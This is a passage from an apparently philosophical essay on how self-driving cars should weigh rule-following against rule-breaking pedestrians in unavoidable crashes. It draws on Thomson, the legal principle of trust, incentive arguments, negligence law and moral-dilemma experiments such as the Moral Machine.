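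Agreeing with Thomson means giving the convalescent's death at least as much weight as the deaths of five workmen. A smaller weight is enough in the sidewalk case, where the car stays in its lane once the rule-follower's risk counts 2.5 times as much as a rule-breaker's. But a pedestrian on the sidewalk also has a weaker assurance than the convalescent at the picnic tables, because no official has guaranteed that vehicles will stay off the sidewalk whatever happens. The convalescent's right is against the Mayor, who made the promise, while a stranger at the switch promised nothing. A carmaker is like the stranger unless fair play, or the traffic law that binds all drivers, obliges it to honor the city's assurance too.

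The warning gives less support than the guarantee. Thomson doubts that track workmen lose their right not to be run over when they knowingly take a dangerous job. Nobody asks them, when they sign on, to agree to be killed so that others can live. Someone who crosses on red also knows that roads are dangerous but has not agreed to be hit in another person's place.

### The principle of trust in traffic law

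German, Austrian and Swiss law contain a principle of trust, the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, which turns the third premise into a legal rule. Austria's version, in JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960*, requires constant caution and mutual consideration but lets every road user trust that others will follow the rules of the road. Swiss courts derive the principle from the Road Traffic Act's general duty not to obstruct or endanger others who are using the road properly.

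Puppe's *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz* explains why German law needs the principle. Drivers have a general duty not to endanger anyone, but if they had to prepare for every possible violation, such as someone cutting in or stepping out, they could not drive at all. They may therefore trust others to behave correctly, even though experience shows that many people break traffic rules. Some formal models for self-driving cars make the same assumption. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1994), describes the principle as a form of permitted risk that limits the care a road user must take. German law earlier followed an "axiom of distrust", which Kirschbaum says ended in the early 1930s.

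The law protects people's expectation that others will follow the rules, even though everyone knows that some won't, and this supports the reliance argument. A pedestrian may count on drivers to keep off the sidewalk without first checking how often they do. But the principle covers only which precautions people must take, not whom a driver should hit when a collision is unavoidable.

One might still read the principle of trust as a reward for obedience. The OGH (1962) held that it benefits only those who have themselves taken the care that road safety requires. In a Bavarian case that Puppe discusses, a woman drove through a town at 85 km/h or more where the limit was 50. Just past the sign that marked the end of the town and of the limit, an elderly man stepped into the road without looking, and she could not avoid killing him. The court upheld her conviction, partly on the ground that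 only people who obey traffic law may rely on the principle.

Puppe thinks this was a mistake. The driver had been speeding in the town, but her speed was legal once she had passed the sign, and an earlier offence does not cancel a person's right to trust others afterwards. Puppe thinks the restriction exists because nobody may neglect a duty in the hope that someone else's care will prevent the accident. If that is right, losing the benefit of the principle is not a penalty for bad conduct, and the restriction does not support the idea that people who cross on red forfeit protection. It does mean that they cannot excuse themselves by saying that drivers should have stopped.

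### What a car owes a child near the curb

The exceptions to the principle require drivers to take more care around people who may be unable to follow the rules. JUSLINE lists children, people with impaired vision who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose conspicuous behavior shows that they cannot recognize the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Austrian drivers must slow down around them and be ready to brake, to rule out endangering them. Swiss law requires special care towards children, frail people and the old, and whenever there are signs that a road user will not behave correctly. German law makes similar exceptions.

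In Austria, the OGH (1970) requires drivers to slow almost to walking pace when children are walking along the edge of the road, and considers 40 km/h too fast. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 meters per second squared, a car needs about 13 meters to stop from 40 km/h and a little over 1 meter from 7 km/h. If a child runs out 5 meters ahead, a driver going 40 km/h has to choose between hitting the child and swerving, whereas a driver going 7 km/h can stop in time.

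Under Austrian law, a car's software should not wait for certainty that a small figure is a child. The OGH (1983) held that drivers may no longer trust a person to follow the rules once objective features justify assuming that the person is a child, and the OGH (1963) applied this exception even when adults are near. However, the OGH (1974) limited the exception to places where circumstances suggest that children may use the roadway, and the OGH (1980) allowed drivers to trust a child whose correct behavior they can reliably recognize. According to DGUV's *Regreß*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1993 that a warning sign for children means that drivers should expect, at any time of day, a child to enter the road suddenly.

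Under the principle of trust, a child's likely violation is a reason for the car to slow down beforehand. A responsibility discount based only on legality would instead give less weight to the safety of a child who runs after a ball. Slowing down for children requires software to distinguish people by age. The German ethics commission prohibited such distinctions in unavoidable accidents, but here the software makes the distinction before any accident has become unavoidable, and doing so takes no protection from anyone else.

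The exception for warning signs may matter even more for self-driving cars than the exception for children. A human driver can honestly fail to notice that a man at the curb is looking at his phone, but a self-driving car may estimate the probability that each person it detects will step into the road, so it always has some evidence. If any evidence counted as a warning sign, the car could never rely on pedestrians to follow the rules and would crawl past every one of them. Its designers have to choose how high the probability must be before the car stops relying on a pedestrian, and the statutes don't specify a threshold.

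Legislators could also set the principle aside for self-driving cars. Puppe notes that they are free to create duties to guard against other people's wrongdoing. A hotel, for example, must keep its escape routes clear and cannot defend a blocked staircase by saying it trusted people not to commit arson. A law could likewise require cars to be ready for jaywalkers wherever jaywalking is common.

### Who relies on what

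Hardly anyone on a sidewalk has thought about how a car would behave in a forced choice. Thomson's convalescent would have eaten elsewhere without the Mayor's guarantee, but the person on the sidewalk would almost certainly have walked there whatever the car's policy. If a harm-minimizing policy added one death for every 100 million walks, no sensible person would change their route because of it.

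A defender of the argument can say that people rely on a broader rule, that vehicles stay off sidewalks, and would behave very differently without it. Bank customers similarly rely on the bank not to spend their savings, without considering what it might do in a particular emergency. This seems right, but it also makes the breach of expectation smaller, because if cars leave the road only in rare forced choices, the broader rule still holds on almost every walk and people can keep planning by it.

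A baby in a stroller on the sidewalk has no beliefs about traffic and has given up no other option, yet nobody thinks a car may mount the curb more readily because of that. One could say that the parent relied on the rules on the baby's behalf. A simpler answer is that the rules entitle everyone on the sidewalk to safety, whatever they believe, but then the entitlement doesn't depend on actual reliance. The second premise becomes less important too. If the burden of complying mattered, someone who had walked ten minutes to reach a crosswalk would have a stronger claim than someone strolling along a sidewalk, which is hard to believe.

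Rule-breakers also rely on others. Where everyone crosses in the middle of the block, people step out because they expect drivers to brake, and they are usually right. Puppe's discussion of priority at junctions shows how the law treats such expectations. A driver who has priority must brake on seeing that another driver is about to ignore it. If they collide anyway, the other driver cannot plead that he expected the first to brake, because the duty to brake for rule-breakers does not make their expectation legitimate.

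In the sidewalk case, the car can brake as hard as possible whichever way it steers, so the three people in the road get the braking they expected even if it stays in its lane. Swerving onto the sidewalk would save them, but few pedestrians count on a car doing that when they step into the road.

The argument has a less welcome result when the two groups trade places and the rule-follower is in the car's lane, crossing on green. Someone who waited for the signal has relied on the rules at least as much as someone on a sidewalk. If reliance makes their risk count more than 2.5 times as much as a rule-breaker's, the car should swerve into the three rule-breakers. Anyone who rejects that result has to give reliance less weight.

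### Announcing the policy

Suppose a government announces that, starting next January, self-driving cars will drive onto the sidewalk whenever this reduces total expected harm. People who read the announcement will stop believing that cars always stay off sidewalks. If hitting pedestrians there were wrong only because they didn't expect it, hitting people who had read the announcement would no longer be wrong.

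But an announcement can change what people predict without changing what they are entitled to. A gang that announces it will rob everyone on a certain street gains no right to rob them, even though it gave fair warning. The Mayor could withdraw his guarantee before anyone sat down to lunch, because he was the one who gave it, and a convalescent who came anyway could no longer appeal to it. A carmaker that publishes its settings is more like the gang, because it cannot repeal the rule that keeps vehicles off sidewalks. A legislature can change that rule, so it is more like the Mayor if it gives enough notice.

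How a valid change in the law affects the sidewalk case depends on how much of the rule-follower's extra protection came from the assurance. Suppose that before the change, the risk to the person on the sidewalk counted three times as much as a rule-breaker's. Swerving would count as 1.8 expected deaths against 1.5 for staying in lane, so the car would stay in lane. If all the extra weight came from the assurance, the change reduces the 1.8 to 0.6, and the car swerves. If half came from the assurance and half from an objection to redirecting danger, the multiplier falls from three to two. Swerving then counts as 1.2, and the car still swerves.

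The person on the sidewalk could still complain that the warning was useless, or even that acting on it put them in danger. Suppose that just one person has crossed on red and has a 0.5 probability of dying if the car goes straight. Swerving would kill the person on the sidewalk with a probability of 0.6, so the car stays in its lane. Now suppose that the person on the sidewalk has read the announcement and walks close to the buildings, where a swerving car would kill them with a probability of only 0.4. The car now swerves because that is the less harmful option, so the precaution has raised their risk from zero to 0.4. This is Goodall's helmet problem again. With three people in the road, the same precaution would have reduced the risk from 0.6 to 0.4, but pedestrians cannot know in advance which situation they will meet.

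This complaint is about whether the new rule is fair, and it would be just as strong if nobody had relied on the old one. Reliance tends to favor whatever rules are already in force. If cars had been swerving onto sidewalks for twenty years under a well-known law, people who stumbled into the road by accident could object to a sudden switch to protecting sidewalks because they had counted on the old law. The reliance argument therefore shows that a legislature should give notice before changing the rule, but not which rule it should choose.

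There is reason to value places where people can feel safe without watching the traffic. A parent who stops letting a child walk to school because cars may mount the curb has lost something, even if no car ever does. The formula for total expected harm omits that loss because it counts only the people cars might hit.

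## Incentives: how a protection rule changes behaviour

The formula also treats people's conduct as fixed, but it may depend on what cars do. If cars swerve away from people who cross on red whenever this saves lives, those people lose no protection by being reckless, and someone on the sidewalk bears part of the risk. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear some of the consequences. If cars protected rule-followers instead, crossing on red would become more dangerous and fewer people might do it. Total harm could then fall over time, even though the car does more harm in the sidewalk case. Rule consequentialists could defend Kauppinen's account this way. Geisslinger and his colleagues also appeal to incentives to defend their trajectory planner.

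The incentive argument is only about harm, so someone who counts everyone equally can accept it. The dispute is then whether to minimize harm in each case or to choose the policy that minimizes it overall, and the answer depends largely on how people respond to a protection rule.

### Judging policies instead of cases

The philosopher Brad Hooker defends rule-consequentialism, the theory behind this argument, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In his view, an act is wrong when it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. The time and effort needed to teach a code count against it, and benefits to the worst off count somewhat more than benefits to others. Swerving onto the sidewalk could therefore be wrong even when it would save lives that day, just as breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would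 do slightly more good.

Critics call this rule worship because, by the time the three people are in front of the car, the rule has already failed to deter them, and staying in lane adds 0.9 expected deaths with no benefit. But the rule can deter people only if they expect cars to follow it. Human drivers can hardly commit in advance to how they will steer in a panic, whereas a manufacturer can decide a car's response years earlier. A cynical manufacturer might announce that its cars stay in lane but secretly program them to swerve, which would deter people without the extra expected deaths until crash records exposed the lie. Hooker's theory gives this deception little support, because it evaluates codes that people learn and live by.

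However, the theory doesn't make the constraint absolute. Hooker's code includes a duty to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules, so it might require the car to stay in its lane if three people were at risk but not if 300 were. The theory also favors a simple rule because, although software could follow one with thousands of exceptions, a rule can influence pedestrians only if they know it.

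### The break-even condition

Because the policy costs 0.9 expected lives each time it decides the outcome, it reduces total harm only if it prevents more than 0.9 deaths elsewhere for each such event. Let n be the number of sidewalk cases that still occur under the policy, m the number it prevents, and d the number of deaths it prevents in ordinary crashes. Each prevented case saves the 0.6 expected deaths that swerving would have caused, so the policy is worthwhile if

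0.9n < 0.6m + d.

If a protection rule prevented no ordinary deaths, it would have to prevent more than 60 percent of sidewalk cases to reduce total deaths. For example, 100 cases in which cars swerve result in 60 expected deaths, and so do 40 cases in which they stay in lane. No rule is likely to deter people that well, so most of the benefit would have to come from preventing ordinary deaths.

Ordinary crashes are far more common than forced choices. This helps the argument, but it also means the rule adds little to the risk of crossing on red. Suppose, purely for illustration, that for every three billion times someone crosses on red, 300 pedestrians die in ordinary crashes and one sidewalk case occurs. Staying in lane raises expected deaths among people who cross on red from 300 to 301.5, or by 0.5 percent. Someone who crosses on red every day for 50 years has about a 1 in 550 chance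 of dying in an ordinary crash, and the rule adds about 1 in 110,000.

To offset the 0.9 extra deaths it causes, the rule must prevent 0.9 of the 300 ordinary deaths, so people would have to cross on red 0.3 percent less often. If forced choices were ten times rarer, the rule would add 0.05 percent to the risk and a 0.03 percent drop in crossings would be enough, so their rarity does not refute the argument. But in both cases people must respond to a change they are very unlikely to notice. Even in the first case, anyone who crosses on red to save half a minute has already accepted a risk 200 times as large as the one the rule adds.

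A fine would deter people more than a protection rule. US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the rule's added risk is equivalent to a cost of less than one cent per crossing. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 fine has an expected cost of five cents and causes no deaths, although police have often enforced such fines unequally. News reports might strengthen the rule's deterrent effect by making people overestimate the risk, but they could also frighten people who cross legally.

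### Crosswalk chicken

Pedestrians have a much larger incentive to step out if they know that cars will brake. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian facing a human driver usually yields, even with the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. But if the car reliably yields, the pedestrian can cross as long as the car has room to stop. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) imagines gridlock in Manhattan in 2050 and children playing basketball on residential streets. City planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or give more streets to pedestrians.

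Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, put numbers on the pedestrian's choice. Crossing safely is worth 1 and waiting is worth −1. If a collision is worth −1,000 and the car stops with probability p, the pedestrian does better by crossing when

p − 1,000 × (1 − p) > −1,

which means that p is above about 99.8 percent, the threshold in their example. A driver who fails to stop once in 100 times is below it, and a car that fails once in 10,000 times is above it. Their model also includes penalties. If a car is certain to stop, crossing is better than waiting by 2, so an expected penalty greater than 2 makes waiting the better choice.

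However, a car that minimizes total harm and a car that protects rule-followers both brake for a jaywalker, so pedestrians can exploit either one equally well. The protection rule makes a difference only when the car cannot stop and could steer towards somebody else. Even if Millard-Ball is right about how people will behave, his model gives little support to a protection rule for those cases.

To reduce the incentive he describes, designers would have to make cars less likely to brake. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a controller that does this. The controller makes the car more likely to slow down as the car and the pedestrian approach each other, but always leaves some chance that it will not, which gives pedestrians a reason to yield. The threat of the car coming uncomfortably close, without hitting them, may be enough. But a car that might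 hit someone it could have stopped for would be endangering that person only to save time. Protecting rule-followers cannot justify this when no rule-follower is in danger.

### How people behave around automated cars

Economists have debated since the 1970s whether people take more risks when cars are safer, an effect called risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American safety regulations had not reduced total road deaths because drivers had offset the benefits by driving more dangerously. He also found some signs that deaths had shifted from vehicle occupants to pedestrians. Later studies have often found smaller effects. In 2003, for example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that people drove less carefully when wearing them.

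Experiments suggest that automated cars make some pedestrians bolder. Şahin and her colleagues had 36 people deliver pizzas in virtual reality, with a small cash reward for crossing the street. Participants jaywalked more often when the next vehicle was automated, mostly because they thought it was less likely to hit them. Signs of formal enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of drivers in China and South Korea, who were more willing to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers.

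Soni and Fox had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. Three emergency stops were necessary, and the pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the person holding the emergency switch and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This is moral hazard on a small scale. However, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and in the model that best fitted the participants' behaviour, a collision was only as bad as a three-second delay, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people treat a risk of death.

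A protection rule may have the least influence on the people who most need to be deterred. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in a convoy. Those who often broke traffic rules were willing to cross through smaller gaps, and those who often made mistakes or behaved aggressively saw less risk in crossing. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people repeatedly use a crosswalk without signals among commercial robotaxis in China. Their trust in the cars rose, and it was higher among people who reported crossing inattentively or seldom yielding. The researchers measured trust rather than how often people took risks, but people who trust cars to stop have less reason to fear a rule that applies only when a car cannot stop.

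Pedestrians learn mainly from what cars usually do. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested 60 people in a simulator where a band of light on an automated car signaled that it would yield. After 36 reliable trials, the light came on but the car kept going, and 35 percent of participants walked into the road. A pedestrian could cross thousands of times without seeing a car that can't avoid hitting someone, so they would learn from experience that cars stop, but almost nothing about where cars steer when they can't.

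Robotaxis have not led to a surge in pedestrian injuries. Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), though its study covers only 2021 to 2024 and gives no separate figure for pedestrians. If all cars were as safe as Waymo's and injuries rose in proportion to risky crossings, there would have to be about 13 times as many risky crossings for pedestrian injuries to return to their old level.

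These figures cannot rule out risk compensation. Pedestrians still mostly meet cars with human drivers, so they cannot yet step out and count on the next car to stop. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle. If someone steps in front of a Waymo that stops and a human driver in the next lane hits them, the crash does not count. Such crashes occurred in one virtual-reality experiment. When an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far lane, young and older adults crossed at shorter gaps, which led to more collisions.

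Robotaxis do not always yield either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week driving past as he tried to use a crosswalk. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Waymo manager says the company has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones become disruptive. Companies thus have a commercial reason to limit how far pedestrians can exploit their cars, whatever the cars do in forced choices. But Fowler had the right of way, so this assertiveness can also disadvantage people who follow the rules.

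### The helmet problem

In Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists, a car that minimizes harm hits the one wearing a helmet. The philosopher Patrick Lin warns that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets. Minimizing harm can also put people who obey the law at greater risk. Goodall cites an analysis of American crash data which found that drunk drivers are twice as likely to die as sober ones in comparable crashes. A car that could detect drunkenness and minimized deaths would therefore steer towards the sober driver.

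As an incentive, though, the effect is probably tiny. Suppose a helmet reduces a rider's chance of dying in a crash from 10 percent to 6.3 percent. A rider without a helmet has k ordinary crashes a year, and one with a helmet has f additional crashes because cars choose to hit them. The helmet increases the risk of death only if

6.3 × (k + f) > 10k,

so f would have to be more than 0.59k. Cars would have to face this choice more than half as often as riders have ordinary crashes. Since such choices are rare, almost everyone would still be safer with a helmet. Someone who dismisses the protection rule because forced choices are too rare to influence jaywalkers should dismiss Lin's worry about incentives for the same reason. The complaint that it is unfair to target careful people remains.

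A responsibility discount solves the problem only if the law requires helmets. The rider without one is then a rule-breaker, and a discount above 0.37 makes the car steer towards that rider instead of the helmeted one. Where adults may ride without helmets, as in most American states, neither rider has broken a rule and the discount doesn't apply. Designers could instead have the car calculate risk as if both riders were equally protected. This would stop penalizing riders for wearing helmets, but the car would save fewer lives than it could by taking helmets into account.

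### What negligence law shows about incentives

Legal economists have long studied how much protection careless people must lose before they become careful. Under contributory negligence, victims whose own carelessness helped cause an accident recover nothing, even from a negligent driver, which resembles a responsibility discount of 1. Under comparative negligence, which Germany uses, they recover a reduced amount. Most American states have switched to comparative negligence, but Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still use contributory negligence.

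In the standard economic model, the harsher rule does not make pedestrians more careful. Suppose an accident has an expected cost of 20 if neither party takes care. The driver can reduce this by 10 by slowing down, which costs 4, and the pedestrian can reduce it by 6 by waiting, which costs 3. Courts treat drivers as negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, so the driver slows down to avoid paying damages. The pedestrian then has no negligent driver to sue and must bear the remaining expected cost of 10, so the pedestrian waits, spending 3 to save 6.

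If one party is careful, the other has the same reason to be careful under both rules. This assumes that courts judge care accurately and that people know the law, but it suggests that the law can deter carelessness without taking all protection away from careless people. Pedestrians also risk their lives whenever they cross the road, which is a far stronger reason for caution than the risk of losing a lawsuit.

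Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposes placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the sidewalk case, this seems to favor the person on the sidewalk, who could have avoided the danger only by staying at home, while the three people in the road could each have waited half a minute. The company, however, might have been able to prevent the danger with even less delay. If slowing down near people at a red signal delays two passengers by three seconds each, the total delay is six seconds, compared with 90 for three pedestrians who wait. But the car would have to slow down every time people gathered there, so this precaution takes less time overall only if they would step out more than once in every 15 times.

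Calabresi wrote about who should pay for accidents, not whom a car should hit. A legislature could make the company pay for every crash, fine people for dangerous crossings, and still require cars to minimize total harm in forced choices. The company would then have a reason to slow its cars, and pedestrians would have another reason to wait. A responsibility discount could weaken the company's incentive to slow down. If its software gave the risk to jaywalkers only 40 percent of its normal weight, the benefit of slowing down near them would be discounted equally, and its cars would approach them faster. Designers could avoid this by applying the discount only in forced choices, but the deterrent would then be as small as calculated above.

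### People who cannot respond to incentives

Small children cannot respond to a rule they don't understand. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. She was crossing with her father and had done nothing wrong, but a toddler who ran into the road would be just as unaware of any penalty. Older children may know the rules and still forget them. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica.

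When some people cannot respond to the policy, it has to prevent more of the remaining cases to break even. In the earlier example, the policy must reduce 100 sidewalk cases to fewer than 40 if it prevents no ordinary deaths. If 30 of the 100 involve only small children or people with severe dementia, the policy cannot prevent those and must reduce the other 70 to fewer than ten, a drop of more than 85 percent. If more than 40 involve people who cannot respond, the policy cannot break even by reducing sidewalk cases alone.

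The rule is unlikely to make parents and carers supervise children more closely, because those who are not already frightened enough by traffic would probably not change in response to a tiny additional risk. It makes more sense to exempt anyone who appears to be a child, as Austrian law does when it limits the trust that drivers may place in pedestrians. An exemption would barely weaken deterrence, even if it also protected some short adults, because few people would start crossing on red in the hope of being mistaken for a child.

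## What people judge in experiments

In experiments about unavoidable crashes, people tend to favor pedestrians who cross legally over those who cross on red. Most would also send a car onto a sidewalk if that would endanger fewer people. These findings are consistent with people caring about rules but caring more about how many people are in danger, though most of the experiments were not designed to compare the two directly.

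### The Moral Machine

The largest of these experiments is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, visitors chose which of two groups would die, with one to five characters in each group. A session had 13 dilemmas, and in 12 of them the groups differed in age, gender, fitness, social status, species or number. The software also randomly varied which group was in the car's path, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

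Crossing signals showed who was crossing legally. A traffic island divided the crosswalk, and in some dilemmas the pedestrians on one side had a green signal while those on the other had a red one. Awad and colleagues used only these dilemmas to measure the effect of legality. They expressed it as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which is how much one attribute changes the probability that a person is spared, averaged over all other attributes. For legality,

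AMCE = P(spared | crossing on green) − P(spared | crossing on red).

Exactly one of the two groups survives, so their probabilities of survival add up to 1. An AMCE of *a* therefore means that people spare the group crossing on green in (1 + *a*)/2 of their choices.

The AMCE for sparing the young over the old was 0.49, so the younger group survived in about 75 percent of choices. Awad and colleagues chart the worldwide AMCE for legality without printing its value. It ranks fourth of the nine attributes, behind sparing humans over pets, sparing more lives and sparing the young. Their country estimates for legality range from roughly 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 for both age and number of lives. Pedestrians crossing on green therefore survived in roughly 62 to 73 percent of choices, depending on the country. The preference for letting the car go straight was much weaker, at 0.06.

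The experiment probably understates how much people care about legality when nothing else is at stake. Someone who always saves humans over dogs can't show any concern for the signal when the dogs are crossing on green. Awad and colleagues expected legality to have a larger effect if they included dilemmas in which the two groups were otherwise alike. They also found larger effects among visitors who opened a text description of the dilemma, so some others may have overlooked details such as the signal's color.

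Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their moral preferences were. The preference for sparing lawful pedestrians was about equally strong in all three, while age mattered much less in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. But the preference for lawful pedestrians was stronger in richer countries and in those that scored higher on the rule of law, a World Bank measure of how people perceive the quality of laws and institutions. A one-standard-deviation increase in that score was associated with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in sparing rule-followers over rule-breakers. The preference can vary between countries but hardly at all between clusters because the difference is small and each cluster contains both richer and poorer countries (Japan and Pakistan are both in the Eastern one).

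Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. They think this limits how far other countries could adopt the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing non-involved parties. However, a pedestrian who crosses on red may still be non-involved under that rule, so people's preferences about crossing signals are weak evidence of what they would think of the rule.

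The visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Reweighting the American answers to match the US population barely changed the strongest effects. However, reweighting cannot correct for differences between people who visit such a website and people who don't. Visitors knew for certain who was crossing illegally, but not whether those people had been reckless or had made an honest mistake.

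### Why an AMCE is not an exchange rate

An AMCE cannot show how many extra deaths people would accept to protect a rule-follower. Suppose the two groups are the same size in 35 percent of dilemmas. In one country, everyone saves the larger group and considers the signal only when the numbers are equal. The signal then decides 35 percent of dilemmas, so the AMCE for legality is 0.35. In another country, 35 percent of people always save the group crossing on green, whatever the numbers, and everyone else ignores the signal. The AMCE is again 0.35, even though 35 percent of people in the second country would let 30 rule-breakers die to save one rule-follower and nobody in the first would let even two die.

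People in the first country use legality as a tie-breaker, while a large minority in the second treat it as a constraint. A designer who knew only the average marginal component effect (AMCE) could not tell whether the public wanted a tie-breaker, a constraint, or a responsibility discount in between.

To measure the exchange rate, an experiment would have to make participants choose between saving one person crossing on green and N similar people crossing on red, and raise N until each participant switches to saving the group. A participant who saves the rule-follower over three rule-breakers but not over four has an exchange rate between 3 and 4, or a discount between about 0.67 and 0.75. A participant who never switches may support a constraint, or may have an exchange rate higher than the largest N tested.

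Participants would also have to make the same choices when both groups are crossing on green, because some people refuse to count lives at all. Swapping the groups' positions would rule out reluctance to swerve as the explanation. Telling some participants that the people on red were racing each other, and others that a broken signal had misled them, would separate the effect of liability from that of illegality alone. Researchers could use the Moral Machine's raw data to answer part of this, since its dilemmas include single pedestrians against groups of up to five, but not to find out whether anyone would sacrifice more than five people crossing on red to save one crossing on green.

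### Sidewalks in virtual reality

Virtual reality experiments have come closer to this design, although they compare a sidewalk with a road instead of a green signal with a red one. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) report on the same 189 participants, so their results should not count as separate findings. The participants, whose average age was 24, sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car moving at 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose a lane. In six trials, between two and seven men stood in a one-lane street and one man stood on the sidewalk. The car tilted and made a noise if it mounted the curb, and the screen went black before any collision.

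When two men stood in the road and one on the sidewalk, 85 percent of participants drove onto the sidewalk. With three or more in the road, about 92 percent did. When there was no sidewalk and the single man stood in another traffic lane, only seven of the 189 participants hit two men instead of one, so about 96 percent spared the larger group. The sidewalk therefore changed the choice of roughly one participant in nine when the numbers were two against one, and fewer when the difference was larger. Faulhaber and colleagues had expected a larger effect because people on a sidewalk expect to be safe and people who step into the street accept some risk, which is close to the argument from reliance.

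Faulhaber and colleagues found that a model with a "switch point" between two and three people in the road fitted the choices best. In their model, the switch point is where the share of participants driving onto the sidewalk stops rising, not an exchange rate of about 2.5. Most participants already endangered one person on the sidewalk to spare two in the road, which implies an exchange rate below 2 and therefore a discount below 0.5. Bergmann and colleagues found that 2.6 percent of participants never drove onto the sidewalk, even to spare seven people. Those participants may have been applying a constraint, or a discount of more than about 0.86.

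The car always started in the road in the sidewalk trials, so participants could protect the man on the sidewalk by doing nothing. Some of them may simply have been reluctant to swerve, but this probably explains little, since their choices in the trials with two traffic lanes did not depend on where the car started. A more serious limit is that nothing indicated whether the men standing in the road had been careless. Bergmann and colleagues call for further experiments in which the people in the road are clearly inattentive, reckless or malicious.

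Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, asked people to judge a car's actions rather than steer it themselves. In their first study, 184 people in virtual reality watched a car in the middle of the road veer towards either a group on the sidewalk or a group twice as large on the road. Since the car had to turn either way, reluctance to swerve could not favor either group. In an estimated 84 percent of judgments, participants found it more acceptable to endanger the smaller group on the sidewalk. Whether they watched as a passenger, an observer or one of the pedestrians made no significant difference.

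In their second study, 368 people online saw animations of a car that could go straight, endangering one to four pedestrians, or swerve into a single person. That person stood on a sidewalk in some animations and on another road in others. The estimated probability of preferring the swerve was 76 percent when the person was on the sidewalk and 88 percent when the person was on the road. The car had to swerve to hit the single person in both versions, so the 12-percentage-point difference is good evidence that the sidewalk itself makes people less willing to have the car hit someone there.

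| Experiment | People at risk | Preferred endangering the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Bergmann and colleagues, 189 drivers | 1 on sidewalk, 2 in road | 85% |
| Same participants | 1 on sidewalk, 3 to 7 in road | About 92% |
| Kallioinen and colleagues, 184 viewers | 1 against 2, or 2 against 4 | 84% |
| Their online study, 368 viewers | 1 on sidewalk, 1 to 4 in road | 76% |

Most participants in these experiments would probably have made the car swerve in the original sidewalk case. But the three people in the road in that case crossed against the signal, and participants might have judged them less generously than people who were just standing there. Faulhaber and colleagues also found that most participants spared a child in the road rather than an adult on the sidewalk, so age, as well as numbers, outweighed being on the sidewalk.

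How a dilemma is presented may matter less in traffic than in other moral dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared virtual driving with text on a screen and found similar choices. Participants spared children about 90 percent of the time under all conditions. The difference can be much larger in the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) describes an experiment in which 70 percent of participants pushed him in virtual reality, but only 20 percent of survey respondents approved of doing so.

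Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed 29 papers and found a general tendency to minimize harm. However, their summary table lists none of the 13 studies of driving and other practical settings as varying whether pedestrians crossed legally. They also describe an experiment that gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. Even when the alternative path was empty, only 62.5 percent avoided a group of five people. This counts against Kauppinen's suggestion that humans take over where collisions with people are likely, because drivers who can't reliably steer into an empty lane are unlikely to judge in the same two seconds who was reckless.

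### When people can choose equal treatment

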